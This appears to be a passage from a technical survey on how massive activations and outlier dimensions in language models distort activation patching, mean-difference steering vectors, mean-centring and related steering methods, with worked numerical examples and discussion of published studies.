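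Replacing massive activations with their average did much less harm than replacing them with zero, but without a start marker it still raised perplexity on web text by about 7% in both Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. Both models have massive activations at some content words, where the values may depend more on the text.

The choice of tokens to average also matters. Owen and colleagues calculated separate averages for first tokens and for later tokens with massive activations, because their activations differ greatly in size. Averaging a dimension over all tokens would be a mistake, because massive activations are rare. If a value of 2,557 occurs at two tokens in 4,096 and the rest are near zero, the average is about 1.2, and replacing the massive values with it is practically the same as setting them to zero.

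### The channel that switches massive activations on

An edit can also prevent a massive activation from forming. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* traces massive activations to the input of the feed-forward network that produces them. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this network is in the second layer. For one random text, dimension 894 of the network's normalised input was 8.8 at the first token, while every other dimension was below 2. At the other tokens, dimension 894 was between about −0.8 and 1.0.

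The network calculates

y = W_down( SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h )

where h is the input and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. Suppose dimension 894 has a large value x. Both W_gate h and W_up h then grow in proportion to x, so their product grows with x²:

y ≈ x² · y*

The vector y* depends only on the network's weights. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single neuron accounts for nearly all of it, and that neuron writes almost entirely to the dimensions where massive activations appear. Raising the input from 1 to 8.8 multiplies this part of the output by about 77 (8.8 squared). When the researchers fed the network random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in dimension 894, but not if it was in dimension 0 or 1742.

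All six models examined, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, have a channel that triggers the massive activations. In three of them, the channel has to be strongly negative rather than positive. In LLaMA2-7B the channel is dimension 310, while the massive activations are in dimensions 1415 and 2533. A researcher who protects only the known outlier dimensions could therefore still disturb the one that triggers them.

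To test the effect of such a disturbance, the researchers overwrote dimension 894 at the first token in ten sentences. The average share of attention that the first token received in the next layer fell from 0.89 without the edit to about 0.46 when the value was set to −7.5 or lower. The other tokens' share therefore rose from 0.11 to about 0.54. Part of the remaining 0.46 is unavoidable, because the first token can attend only to itself. In a ten-token sentence, perfectly even attention would give the first token an average share of 0.29.

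The results also suggest that this channel is not the only trigger. The share of attention stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5, including zero, so deleting the channel's value did not remove the effect. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* attributes the trigger to a direction across many dimensions, and the first token's other dimensions may be enough to activate it. A large value in dimension 894 can create massive activations, but there is weaker evidence that they depend on it.

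An edit before this network could interfere by changing the channel directly or by adding a large vector in other dimensions, which shrinks the channel because RMSNorm then divides by a larger number. If the vector doubles the root mean square without changing dimension 894, the network receives 4.4 instead of 8.8, and by the x² rule its contribution falls to about a quarter. An edit could also push an ordinary token over the threshold and create a massive activation at that token. The network is in the second layer of four of the six models and no later than the fifth in the others, so edits to the middle layers, where most steering takes place, come too late to stop the values from forming.

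In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) edited weights instead of activations. They zeroed the weights that feed the five most active neurons in the network that creates massive activations. In Llama-3-8B, these are about 0.0005% of all weights, and zeroing them raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.75 to 105. In the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, perplexity rose from 1.41 to 1,786. When they instead kept those weights in Llama-3-8B and zeroed all the others in the two matrices that contain them, perplexity rose only to 10.2.

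### Massive activations at different positions

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives a typical example of activation patching. The researcher saves an activation from the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it into a run on a prompt about the Colosseum. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation probably carries something the answer depends on.

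This reasoning assumes that the inserted activation differs from the original only in what it represents. This assumption can fail for the massive activation at the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B. For example, if each word and full stop is one token, the first full stop is token 3 in "He slept. The dog barked." and token 4 in "He slept late. The dog barked."

Copying token 3 from the shorter prompt to the longer one puts values in the thousands at the position of "late". Later layers then receive almost nothing from that token's ordinary dimensions, and later tokens may attend to it heavily. Copying token 4 ("The") removes the longer prompt's massive activation at its full stop. This is probably milder than the deletion by Sun and colleagues, because the first token keeps its own massive activation. Either copy could change the answer for reasons unrelated to when anyone slept.

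This can happen even when both prompts have the same number of tokens. Changing "He slept. Then she left." to "He slept, then she left." keeps the token count the same but moves the first full stop from position 3 to the end.

A start marker can also move massive activations. Oh and colleagues ran the same text through Mistral-7B with the marker in different places. Without the marker, the massive activation was at the first full stop, not the first token. With the marker at the beginning, it was at the marker instead. When they inserted the marker somewhere after the first full stop, both tokens had massive activations. So if a researcher saves activations from a run with the marker and patches them into a run without it, the large values are at different tokens in the two runs, even if every word is aligned.

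In LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, Sun and colleagues found massive activations at the same positions with and without the marker. They also found that Mixtral-8x7B loses its massive activation at line breaks after chat training, which could cause problems for anyone patching from a base model into its chat version. Swapping the first token should be safe in the Llama and Qwen models that *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* examined, because more than 98% of the vocabulary produces massive activations in first position. A first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies a fixed linear map to it, whatever text follows.

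The risk also depends on what the researcher patches. The residual stream contains massive activations through most of the model's layers. The output of a single layer usually doesn't, because the values that the middle layers add to those dimensions are 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The exceptions are the few feed-forward networks that create or cancel the massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, these are in layers 2 and 31. If a patching experiment shows a sharp peak at just those layers, researchers should check whether the patched positions contain massive activations before interpreting it.

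### How patching studies may be affected

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested whether models gather the content of a sentence at its full stop. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on simple logic questions. They then zeroed the whole activation at full stops and question marks in one test, and at all the other tokens in a second. They called punctuation sufficient if accuracy stayed high in the second test. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

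They did not check for massive activations. The second test zeroes the first token along with everything else, which removes any massive activation there. GPT-2 barely changes when it loses those values, but some Gemma models collapse. So part of the difference between the models may come from how well each one tolerates the deletion, rather than from where it stores information. GPT-2's massive activations are only at the first token, so they are unlikely to explain why zeroing its punctuation did so much damage.

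Chauhan and colleagues also swapped two prompts' activations at the first full stop. In Gemma, this had almost no effect on the answers. The full stop may still have held a summary of the sentence. If it also had a massive activation, RMSNorm would have shrunk the summary almost to nothing before the next layer used it, so the swap would have had little effect. We don't know whether this Gemma model has a massive activation there.

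*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) patches activations between prompts of different lengths. The method aligns section headings and option labels, then estimates matching positions between them, which could pair a full stop with a neighbouring word. For the residual stream, the study patches only the last token before the model's choice, which removes most of this risk. The estimated positions could still cause problems for feed-forward outputs in the layers that create or cancel massive activations.

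### Evidence from tests that spare the first token

No published study appears to have directly tested how outliers affect activation patching by comparing the same patch with the massive activations moved, matched and held fixed. The closest evidence comes from a different edit. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) studied how a model's first yes-or-no answer influences its next one and traced the influence to one direction. To remove that influence, Armstrong replaced each activation's component along the direction with an average.

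In Gemma-2-27B, replacing the values with their averages at every token raised perplexity by 1,440%. Leaving the first token unchanged cut the increase to 10%. In the other 18 chat models, leaving it unchanged kept the increase to 1.3% or less, while the edit still removed most of the influence. Armstrong calculated the averages without first tokens, so they were typical of ordinary text. Using such an average at a first token can remove part of a massive activation, much as a zero would.

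It is harder to explain why sparing every position with a massive activation in Gemma-2-27B left perplexity 161% higher, much worse than sparing the first token alone. Knowing which positions have large values is evidently not enough to tell which tokens are safe to edit.

### Choosing what to put in

Patching studies already have good reasons to use matched prompts. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: replacing key words with similar ones of equal token length, and adding random noise to the key words' embeddings. In GPT-2 XL, the peak apparent importance of some feed-forward layers was two to five times higher with noise than with word swaps. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that did not occur in training, and that the experiment partly measures the resulting breakdown. They did not look at outliers, but zeroing a massive activation is an extreme case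 of the same problem. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) follows their advice to use matched prompts, changing a single noun, verb or adjective.

The two prompts must match in their start marker and in the position of their first full stop or line break, or the outliers may appear at different positions in the two runs. Checking both runs for massive activations is safer than relying on a list of punctuation. Armstrong's prompts are a good model because the two conversations differ in exactly one token, a "Yes" or a "No" in the same position.

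If a researcher wants to remove information rather than transfer it, replacing an activation with its average for the same layer and kind of token is much safer than setting it to zero. Resampling, which takes the value from a matching token in another text, should work about as well for massive activations because they hardly vary. It also keeps the natural variation in the other dimensions.

A random vector of the same length is a poor substitute for the original at a token with massive activations. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses one as an alternative to an activation from a matched prompt. In LLaMA2-7B, the original vector at such a token has a length of about 2,970, nearly all of it in two dimensions. A random vector of that length has values with magnitudes of around 46 across all dimensions. Normalisation scales both vectors by the same factor, so the next layer receives thousands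 of values with magnitudes near 1 instead of near zero. This is much less of a problem at ordinary tokens.

Another option is to copy all the other dimensions from the saved run but keep the recipient's own values in the few dimensions with massive activations. This leaves the divisor almost unchanged if the recipient has massive activations. It is less suitable for copying from a token with massive activations to one without, because the copied ordinary values then reach the next layer at full strength, although the saved run had shrunk them almost to zero. The patch can therefore reveal information that the model was not using. Holding a dimension fixed at every token would be too broad an edit, since the same dimension may carry useful information at other tokens. Masking a whole dimension, which researchers have tried in Gemma and Qwen, is broader for the same reason.

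*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) includes a control that can catch some of these errors. The researchers patched tokens that are identical in both prompts, as well as the words that differ between the two instructions. If patching the identical tokens also changes the answer, the cause may be position, attention or the size of the activations rather than the instruction. The test is clearest in early layers, because identical tokens can pick up information about the instruction in later layers.

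A more specific control would be to patch only the dimensions with massive activations. These values are nearly constant, so patching them between properly matched prompts should not change the model's answer. If the answer does change, the patch has probably moved or removed a massive activation.

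## Estimating a steering vector from averages: mean-centring and contrastive projection

Activation patching copies a single activation, including its outliers, while a difference in means combines hundreds of activations, and the subtraction cancels any outlier whose value is constant. Outliers distort the difference when their values vary, either randomly from text to text or systematically with a property such as text length.

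### Sampling noise from one dimension

Suppose the values in a dimension vary between texts with standard deviation σ, and each set is a random sample of n texts. Each average then has variance σ²/n, and the difference between the two averages has variance 2σ²/n, even if the true averages are equal.

Take a model with 4,096 dimensions. The ordinary dimensions have a standard deviation of 1, and one outlier dimension has a standard deviation of 100. The true difference between the two sets is a vector of length 5 that lies entirely in the ordinary dimensions. With 1,000 texts per set, the squared length of the estimated vector has three parts:

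- signal: 5² = 25
- noise from the ordinary dimensions: 4,095 × 2/1,000 ≈ 8.2
- noise from the outlier dimension: 2 × 100²/1,000 = 20

The cosine between the estimate and the true vector is therefore about

5 / √(25 + 8.2 + 20) ≈ 0.69

One dimension adds more than twice as much noise as the other 4,095 combined. Without that dimension, the cosine would be 0.87. Reaching the same value with the dimension included takes about 3,400 texts per set.

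| Texts per set | Cosine without the outlier | Cosine with the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

These are typical values, and the ones with the outlier can vary a lot from sample to sample. The ordinary noise is a sum over thousands of dimensions, so it hardly changes, but the outlier's error is a single random number, usually around 4.5 in either direction. The cosine is 0.87 if that error is near 0 and 0.47 if it is 9.

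This also makes it risky to judge a vector by computing it twice from separate samples and comparing the results. Without the outlier, two such vectors would have a cosine of about 0.75. With errors of magnitude 4.5 in the outlier dimension, the cosine drops to about 0.09 if the errors have opposite signs but rises to about 0.85 if they have the same sign, so the vectors can agree strongly because they share an error.

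A noisier vector doesn't necessarily steer worse. An error of 4.5 in a dimension with a standard deviation of 100 is 0.045 standard deviations, the same relative error as in every ordinary dimension. If a researcher adds the vector at its original length, the model still receives the whole signal, and the error shifts the outlier dimension only slightly relative to its usual variation. The error matters more if the researcher first rescales the vector to a fixed length, because it takes up part of that length and leaves less for the signal. It also matters when comparing vectors by cosine similarity or when using the vector's dot product with activations to read them.

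### Pairs of texts, and how fast real vectors settle

Many studies reduce the noise by using pairs, such as the same question followed by two different answers. If paired activations have correlation ρ in some dimension, the noise in that dimension has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n. With a correlation of 0.9 in every dimension, the cosine in the example rises from 0.69 to 0.95.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how quickly such vectors converge as more pairs are averaged, using the chat version of LLaMA2-7B. Each of 36 datasets tests one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Both activations in a pair come from the same multiple-choice question, but with different answer letters at the end. Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors from random subsets of those pairs.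 For most datasets, cosine similarity to the reference passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

The subsets are part of the reference, which inflates these figures. Pure noise would give a cosine of about 0.45 at 100 pairs (√(100/500)). After correction for this overlap, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to about 0.87 with the vector that unlimited pairs would give. That is much higher than the 0.29 or 0.48 in the table, so sampling noise at the answer letter appears to be modest in this model.

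But a stable vector doesn't always steer well. When Braun put an explicit instruction before each question and left out the answer letter, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 in most datasets, but those vectors steered no better on average. Vectors from different prompt formats performed similarly even though their cosines with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. A low cosine with some ideal direction is therefore weak evidence that a vector will fail.

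Robust averages, which give less weight to unusual texts, are another possible remedy, but they can make the steering vector worse. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) tested one on datasets that contained examples of a second behaviour. It partly corrected the vector when the two behaviours were unrelated or opposed. In one case where they were related, it treated the genuine examples as the unusual ones and moved the vector towards the wrong behaviour. A variable outlier dimension could cause similar errors, because it would largely determine the distances used to identify unusual texts.

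### Text length as a hidden difference

Some researchers average each text's activations over all its tokens before averaging over texts. Suppose a dimension holds 2,000 at the first token and about 0 at every other token. Its average is 2,000/20 = 100 in a 20-token text and 2,000/25 = 80 in a 25-token text. If one set contains 20-token texts and the other contains 25-token texts, the steering vector has an entry of 20 in that dimension only because the texts differ in length.

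Collecting more texts doesn't help, because the two averages really do differ. If the true signal has a norm of 5, the cosine cannot exceed 5/√(5² + 20²), or about 0.24. The size of the problem depends on the model. With the first-token peaks that Raman and colleagues measured, the same difference in length would leave an entry of about 91 in Qwen2.5-7B but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The two sets need the same distribution of text lengths, not just the same average length, unless the activation averages leave out the tokens with massive activations. Suppose every text in the first set has 20 tokens, while half the texts in the second have 10 and half have 30. Both sets average 20 tokens, but the outlier dimension averages 100 in the first and 133 in the second (halfway between 200 for the short texts and 66.7 for the long ones).

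Papers differ in which tokens they average over. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) averages over the whole text in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) averages over every token of the prompt. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) leaves out special tokens such as start markers, which removes a massive activation at the marker but not one at the first word.

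Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made a safer choice in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They averaged activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, because they expected the character's emotion to be apparent by then. This also excludes the first token and usually the first full stop.

### Mean-centring

A difference in means needs a second set of texts, and some properties have no natural opposite. Fantasy stories are an example. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed subtracting the average activation of general text instead. They describe an activation from a text with the wanted property as

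xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

Here f is the direction for the property, αᵢ is its strength in this activation, b is an offset that all of the model's activations share, and vᵢ is everything else. Averaging over many texts makes the vᵢ cancel and leaves αf + b, where α is the average strength. The average activation over general text is approximately b, so subtracting it leaves approximately αf.

To show what happens without the subtraction, they used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the model's output matrix to show which words the vector promotes. They averaged GPT-2 XL's activations on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. Without centring, all three averages promoted the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the top words included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

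Centring also improved steering. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations from examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to prompts without examples. At layer 15, centring raised average accuracy over six tasks from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French. In GPT-2 Small, a centred vector from affectionate texts made continuations of toxic comments less toxic than the uncentred version did.

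Jorgensen and colleagues did not test which dimensions make up the offset b. Timkey and van Schijndel found that three dimensions account for nearly all of the average cosine similarity in the final layers of GPT-2, so outlier dimensions are probably a large part of b in that model. The link to steering is only an inference. Centring did not help at every layer of GPT-J, and it did not help most at the layers with the strongest shared direction.

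Because centring doesn't change a difference in means, its main use today is as a substitute for a missing opposite. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common version, which subtracts the average of the whole dataset, including the texts that have the property. This affects only the vector's length:

μ_target − μ_all = (1 − p)(μ_target − μ_rest)

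where p is the proportion of texts with the property. If a fifth of them have it, the vector is 20% shorter but points the same way.

Subtracting the average of many classes also reduces sampling noise, because the average of a large pool has little noise. The variance in each dimension falls from 2σ²/n to just over σ²/n. In the example with 1,000 texts per class, using 50 classes instead of two raises the cosine from 0.69 to about 0.80. Sofroniew and colleagues used 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions and subtracted the average across emotions. Every emotion had stories on the same 100 topics, so differences between topics should also largely cancel.

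### Removing what varies in neutral text

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. They therefore collected activations from emotionally neutral conversations and computed the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which those activations vary most. From every emotion vector, they removed just enough of the top components to cover 50% of the variance in the neutral activations.

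A variable outlier dimension can make this step stop too early. In the example, the outlier dimension accounts for 71% of the total variance (10,000 of 14,095), so the first principal component would be almost exactly that dimension and would meet the 50% target alone. Removing it would delete the outlier's noise and restore the cosine to 0.87, but would leave any unwanted topic or style in the ordinary dimensions. Checking how many components a variance threshold removes, and whether one dimension dominates them, can reveal this problem.

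In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma-2-27B, where it removed 18% of the emotion vectors' variance. The model's activations became invalid numbers in float16 at the layer studied, so Hollowell used bfloat16. Sofroniew and colleagues report that their main findings also hold without the removal, which suggests that this step refines the vectors but isn't what makes them work. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* compares results with and without it to test whether it helps.

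### Contrastive Covariance Steering

The principal components of activations on neutral text capture the directions of greatest general variation, but a high-variance direction can still matter for the property of interest. Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS), from Xenos and colleagues, searches for directions along which activations vary more in the target class than in other classes.

It starts with texts from several classes, for example one class per emotion. Let μ_c be the average activation of class c, and μ_G the average of all the class averages. For each class, CCS computes a scatter matrix:

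S_c = average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over the texts in class c

For any direction w of length 1, wᵀS_c w is the average squared distance of the class's activations from μ_G along w. It is large if the class varies along w or if its average is far from μ_G in that direction. CCS then subtracts the average scatter of the other classes from that of the target class t:

A_t = S_t − r × (average of S_c over the other classes)

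The weight r sets how heavily variation in the other classes counts against a direction. CCS looks for k perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix W, that make the sum of wᵀA_t w as large as possible. This problem has an exact solution, the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues, so the method needs no training. The steering vector is the part of the target's displacement that lies in these directions:

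v_t = WWᵀ(μ_t − μ_G)

Suppose the target's average is 5 away from μ_G along a concept direction, and every class has a variance of 1 along that direction. The target's scatter is then 5² + 1 = 26, and that of the other classes is about 1. Suppose a topic direction also has a scatter of 30 in every class. With r = 1, the concept direction scores 26 − 1 = 25 and the topic direction scores 30 − 30 = 0, so CCS keeps the concept direction. Ordinary principal component analysis would rank the topic direction higher, because its scatter in the target class is 30 rather than 26.

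Xenos and colleagues tested this idea with ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that scores responses from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. They grouped the training texts into five topics and built two datasets, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of the texts from a single topic. The unfiltered vector, μ_t − μ_G, scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed one, a drop of 46%. CCS dropped 12%, to 0.543 on the skewed data. Deleting the known topic direction by hand gave 0.583. On the skewed data, the unfiltered vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, compared with 0.071 for CCS.

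This experiment tests unwanted variation that differs between the training sets, not outlier dimensions. How CCS treats an outlier dimension depends on r. If the outlier dimension in the example has a variance of 10,000 in every class, its score is 10,000 − 10,000r. With r = 0.3, the score is 7,000, and CCS keeps that dimension ahead of everything else. With r = 3, the score is −20,000, and CCS removes it. With r = 1, the score should be 0, but a variance estimated from 1,000 texts has an error of about 450, far more than the concept's 25, so whether CCS keeps the outlier depends on chance.

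In practice, CCS often uses a setting that would remove such a dimension. On Llama-3.1-8B, tuning set r above 1 for 38 of the 50 AxBench concepts and below 1 for eight. The settings were more mixed in the emotion experiments, where tuning set r = 0 for five of the 21 combinations of model and emotion. This turns off the penalty and would keep a variable outlier. Any benefit in those five cases comes from centring and using few directions, not from contrasting the classes.

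In the main comparison, CCS beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B) and four benchmarks, which cover AxBench concepts, personality traits, emotions and truthfulness. Its lead was largest on AxBench, where it scored 48 to 70% above the next best steering method and 75 to 151% above the plain difference in means. Asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better on AxBench, scoring 0.97 in Llama against 0.78 for CCS. With k fixed at 32 and r at 1 for every concept, CCS still scored highest in 10 of the 12 combinations, so tuning explains only part of the lead.

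Further tests measured the effects of centring and projection separately. On AxBench, projection added 0.28 to 0.36 points to a plain difference in means, and 0.17 to 0.19 points to a vector already centred on μ_G. Since full CCS was 0.36 to 0.47 points ahead of the plain difference, centring matters about as much as projection. Some of centring's benefit may come from averaging many classes, which lowers sampling noise. Adding 5 to 10 other concepts gave most of the gain, and results were slightly worse with 50 than with 20.

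CCS also remained more effective than the plain difference in means during long conversations with Qwen3-8B. With CCS, the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept fell from 93% at the start to 80% by the twentieth turn. With the plain difference in means, it fell from 36% to 10%, mainly because the model began repeating itself.

All of these vectors come from activations averaged over every token of the prompt, so differences in prompt length could have affected them. If lengths vary within the other classes too, the massive activation's dimension has a large scatter in those classes, and CCS with r above 1 would remove it. This might account for some of the advantage over the plain difference in means, particularly in Qwen. Repeating the comparison without the first token would show how much. (CCS deletes directions outright, whereas whitening keeps them and divides by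 the covariance. Xenos and colleagues also set the strength of every added vector in proportion to each token's norm.)

### Predicting whether a vector will work

The amount of noise in a steering vector depends on quantities that researchers can measure before they steer anything. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio:

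SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance in set A + total variance in set B)

The total variance is the sum of the variances in all dimensions. For independent samples of n texts, the noise calculation above gives the expected cosine with the true vector directly from this ratio:

cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(n × SNR))

This holds if v in the ratio is the true vector. An estimated v also contains noise, which adds about 1/n to the ratio, so even two sets with no real difference have an SNR of about 1/n. Ratios from datasets of different sizes are therefore not directly comparable.

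Bhattarai and Alhanai computed the ratio for 38 multiple-choice datasets in six chat models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families. They compared it with steerability, which they define as the rise in preference for the target answer per unit of steering strength. The two had a correlation between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the estimated vector matched that direction, roughly as the formula predicts.

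Some of the correlation between SNR and steerability in real models may arise because both depend on the vector's length. If researchers add a vector without rescaling it, a longer vector has more effect per unit of strength, and its length also raises the SNR.

A variable outlier dimension lowers the SNR without necessarily making steering harder. In the example, it adds 10,000 to a variance of 4,095 in each set, which divides the true SNR by 3.4. If it does this equally for every dataset, the datasets keep the same ranking, but a comparison between layers can change if the outlier is larger in some layers than in others. Bhattarai and Alhanai used only the last token, where massive activations are uncommon. The correlations in Gemma 3, a family with exceptionally large activations, were as high as in the other families.

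Another measure, the discriminability index d′, is much more sensitive to outliers. To compute it, Braun projected the training activations onto the steering vector, then divided the distance between the two averages by the typical standard deviation within each set. In the example with 1,000 texts, d′ is about 5.8 without the outlier. With it, the averages are 7.3 apart, but the projected values have a standard deviation of about 61, so d′ is only 0.12. The standard deviation is so large because the projection multiplies the vector's small error in the outlier dimension by that dimension's huge variation. The vector still contains the whole signal, so a low d′ can reflect contamination by one dimension rather than a missing concept. Computing d′ again with that dimension masked would distinguish the two.

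Real results are better than this example might suggest, probably because most of these studies use pairs. In the 36 datasets Braun tested, steering tended to be stronger when d′ was higher, and it lowered the preference for the target answer on fewer questions. On average, steering lowered this preference on about a third of questions, ranging from 3 to 50% across datasets.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d′ to choose the layer. Testing 22 layers at five strengths takes 110 runs per behaviour. They tested only the three layers with the highest d′, which takes 15, and still achieved a median of 97% of the best possible improvement across five behaviours in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Results were weakest for hallucination, where the three layers raised Gemma's rate of target answers from 32% to 76%, while the best layer reached 96%.

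They then repeated the test with free-form answers, computing the vector from the average of the response tokens, the last response token or the last prompt token. The top three layers achieved a median of 90 to 100% of the best improvement, depending on the token choice. For individual prompts, Hundia and colleagues found that an activation's position along the steering vector predicted success on multiple-choice questions when d′ was high, but gave inconsistent results for free-form answers.

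Even when the two sets are clearly separated, steering may fail if later layers don't turn the difference into the wanted output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measures this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer, by checking how often the correct next token ranks first. In five models, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens found none of the answers to five kinds of factual question, although a small trained network could recover over 70% of them. Steering had no effect at that layer but worked in later ones. The method requires the correct answer to be a single token, so it doesn't apply to behaviours such as sycophancy.

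A shared offset could also produce a logit-lens accuracy of zero. If b dominates the output, the same word ranks first for every prompt, as "unthinkable" did for every genre in GPT-2 XL. When Billa added a learned correction for each layer to the logit lens, correct answers appeared two to five layers earlier. That was still later than the trained network could find them, so an offset would explain at most part of the gap.

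## Steering only the largest dimensions: Critical Dimension Steering

The methods covered so far treat outlier dimensions as a source of error. Some researchers instead think these dimensions have large values because they are important to the model's computation, so steering should change only them. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. Its method, Critical Dimension Steering, adds a steering vector only in the dimensions with the largest average activations.

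### Earlier evidence that outliers carry information

*BERT Busters* (2021) found that RoBERTa predicted implausible words after losing two outlier dimensions. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) investigated what such a dimension might contain by fine-tuning eight small models on five tasks, each with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. In each model, they took the dimension with the highest variance and predicted the answer from whether its value was above a threshold.

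In GPT-2 this one dimension gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, against 81.9% for the whole model. The drop was larger in BERT, from 83.6% to 69.4%, and in RoBERTa, from 88.2% to 71.2%. Rudman and colleagues also found that dimensions with more variance usually predicted the answer better. Part of that correlation may come from their method, which tried thresholds in steps of 0.5. These steps are tiny for GPT-2's largest outlier, which has a standard deviation of about 59, but coarse for a dimension that varies by less than 0.5. The models had also been trained on the tasks, so the results show that training can put an answer into an outlier dimension, but not that ordinary language models keep their knowledge there.

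### Masking one dimension at a time

Roh and colleagues worked with models that had no such extra training. They took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, and used 50 to find important dimensions and 50 for evaluation. They set one dimension to zero in every layer, measured accuracy on the evaluation questions, and repeated this for each dimension.

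Masking the most damaging dimension for each subject cut the average accuracy of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small chat model from Google, from 56.53% to 41.97%. In Qwen-3-8B, accuracy fell from 73.30% to 21.97%. In Gemma, about 2,060 of the 2,304 dimensions changed accuracy by no more than 2 points (one question out of 50) when masked, and only 12 lowered it by 4 points or more.

Testing every dimension this way is slow, so Roh and colleagues looked for a shortcut. They scored each dimension j by its size on the other 50 questions:

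sⱼ = (1/L) Σₗ (1/N) Σₙ | (1/T) Σₜ h(l, n, t, j) |

Here h(l, n, t, j) is the value of dimension j in layer l at token t of question n. The formula averages the values over a question's T tokens, takes the absolute value, and then averages over the N questions and L layers. The 100 highest-scoring dimensions included 89.39% of the ten most damaging dimensions and 78.88% of the 20 most damaging. A random set of 100 would include about 4%.

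Size therefore finds the damaging dimensions well, but most of the 100 it selects are harmless to mask. The losses in accuracy, in percentage points, show how quickly the effect fades:

| Rank | Gemma, ranked by damage | Gemma, ranked by size | Qwen, ranked by damage | Qwen, ranked by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.56 | 11.40 | 51.33 | 37.55 |
| 2 | 9.72 | 5.23 | 34.63 | 49.91 |
| 5 | 5.82 | 3.37 | 9.86 | 0.18 |
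| 10 | 4.14 | 3.37 | 4.32 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.73 |

The 11.40-point drop for Gemma's largest dimension should be compared with the 14.56-point drop for Gemma's most damaging dimension, not with Qwen's 51.33. Some of the remaining gap is due to chance, because ranking by damage picks the worst of 2,304 results on the same 50 questions used to measure the loss, while ranking by size uses separate questions.

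Qwen's two largest dimensions account for nearly all of its damage. (Their combined loss is 87.5 points, slightly more than the 86.0 for the two most damaging dimensions, which is impossible if both sets of figures come from the same test.) The loss from the second-largest dimension almost equals the average worst-case loss, so that dimension is probably the most damaging in nearly every subject. The accuracy of 21.97% is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Both facts suggest a general breakdown more than a loss of knowledge about one subject.

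### What dimensions 334, 1046 and 2106 respond to

To find out what the large dimensions represent, Roh and colleagues listed the tokens where each one has its highest value, averaged over layers. Three dimensions in Gemma-2-2B-IT illustrate their claim:

- Dimension 334, the largest, is high at words that name the topic. In a question about cellular respiration, it is about 147 at "biology" and 138 at "Krebs". In maths questions it is high at "mathematics", "probability" and "triangle".
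- Dimension 1046 is associated with numbers and symbols, such as "2", "+" and "∞".
- Dimension 2106 is high at specific biological terms. It is about 43 at "ATP" and 38 at "phosphorylation", and in a question about lipids it is high at "fatty" and "glycerol".

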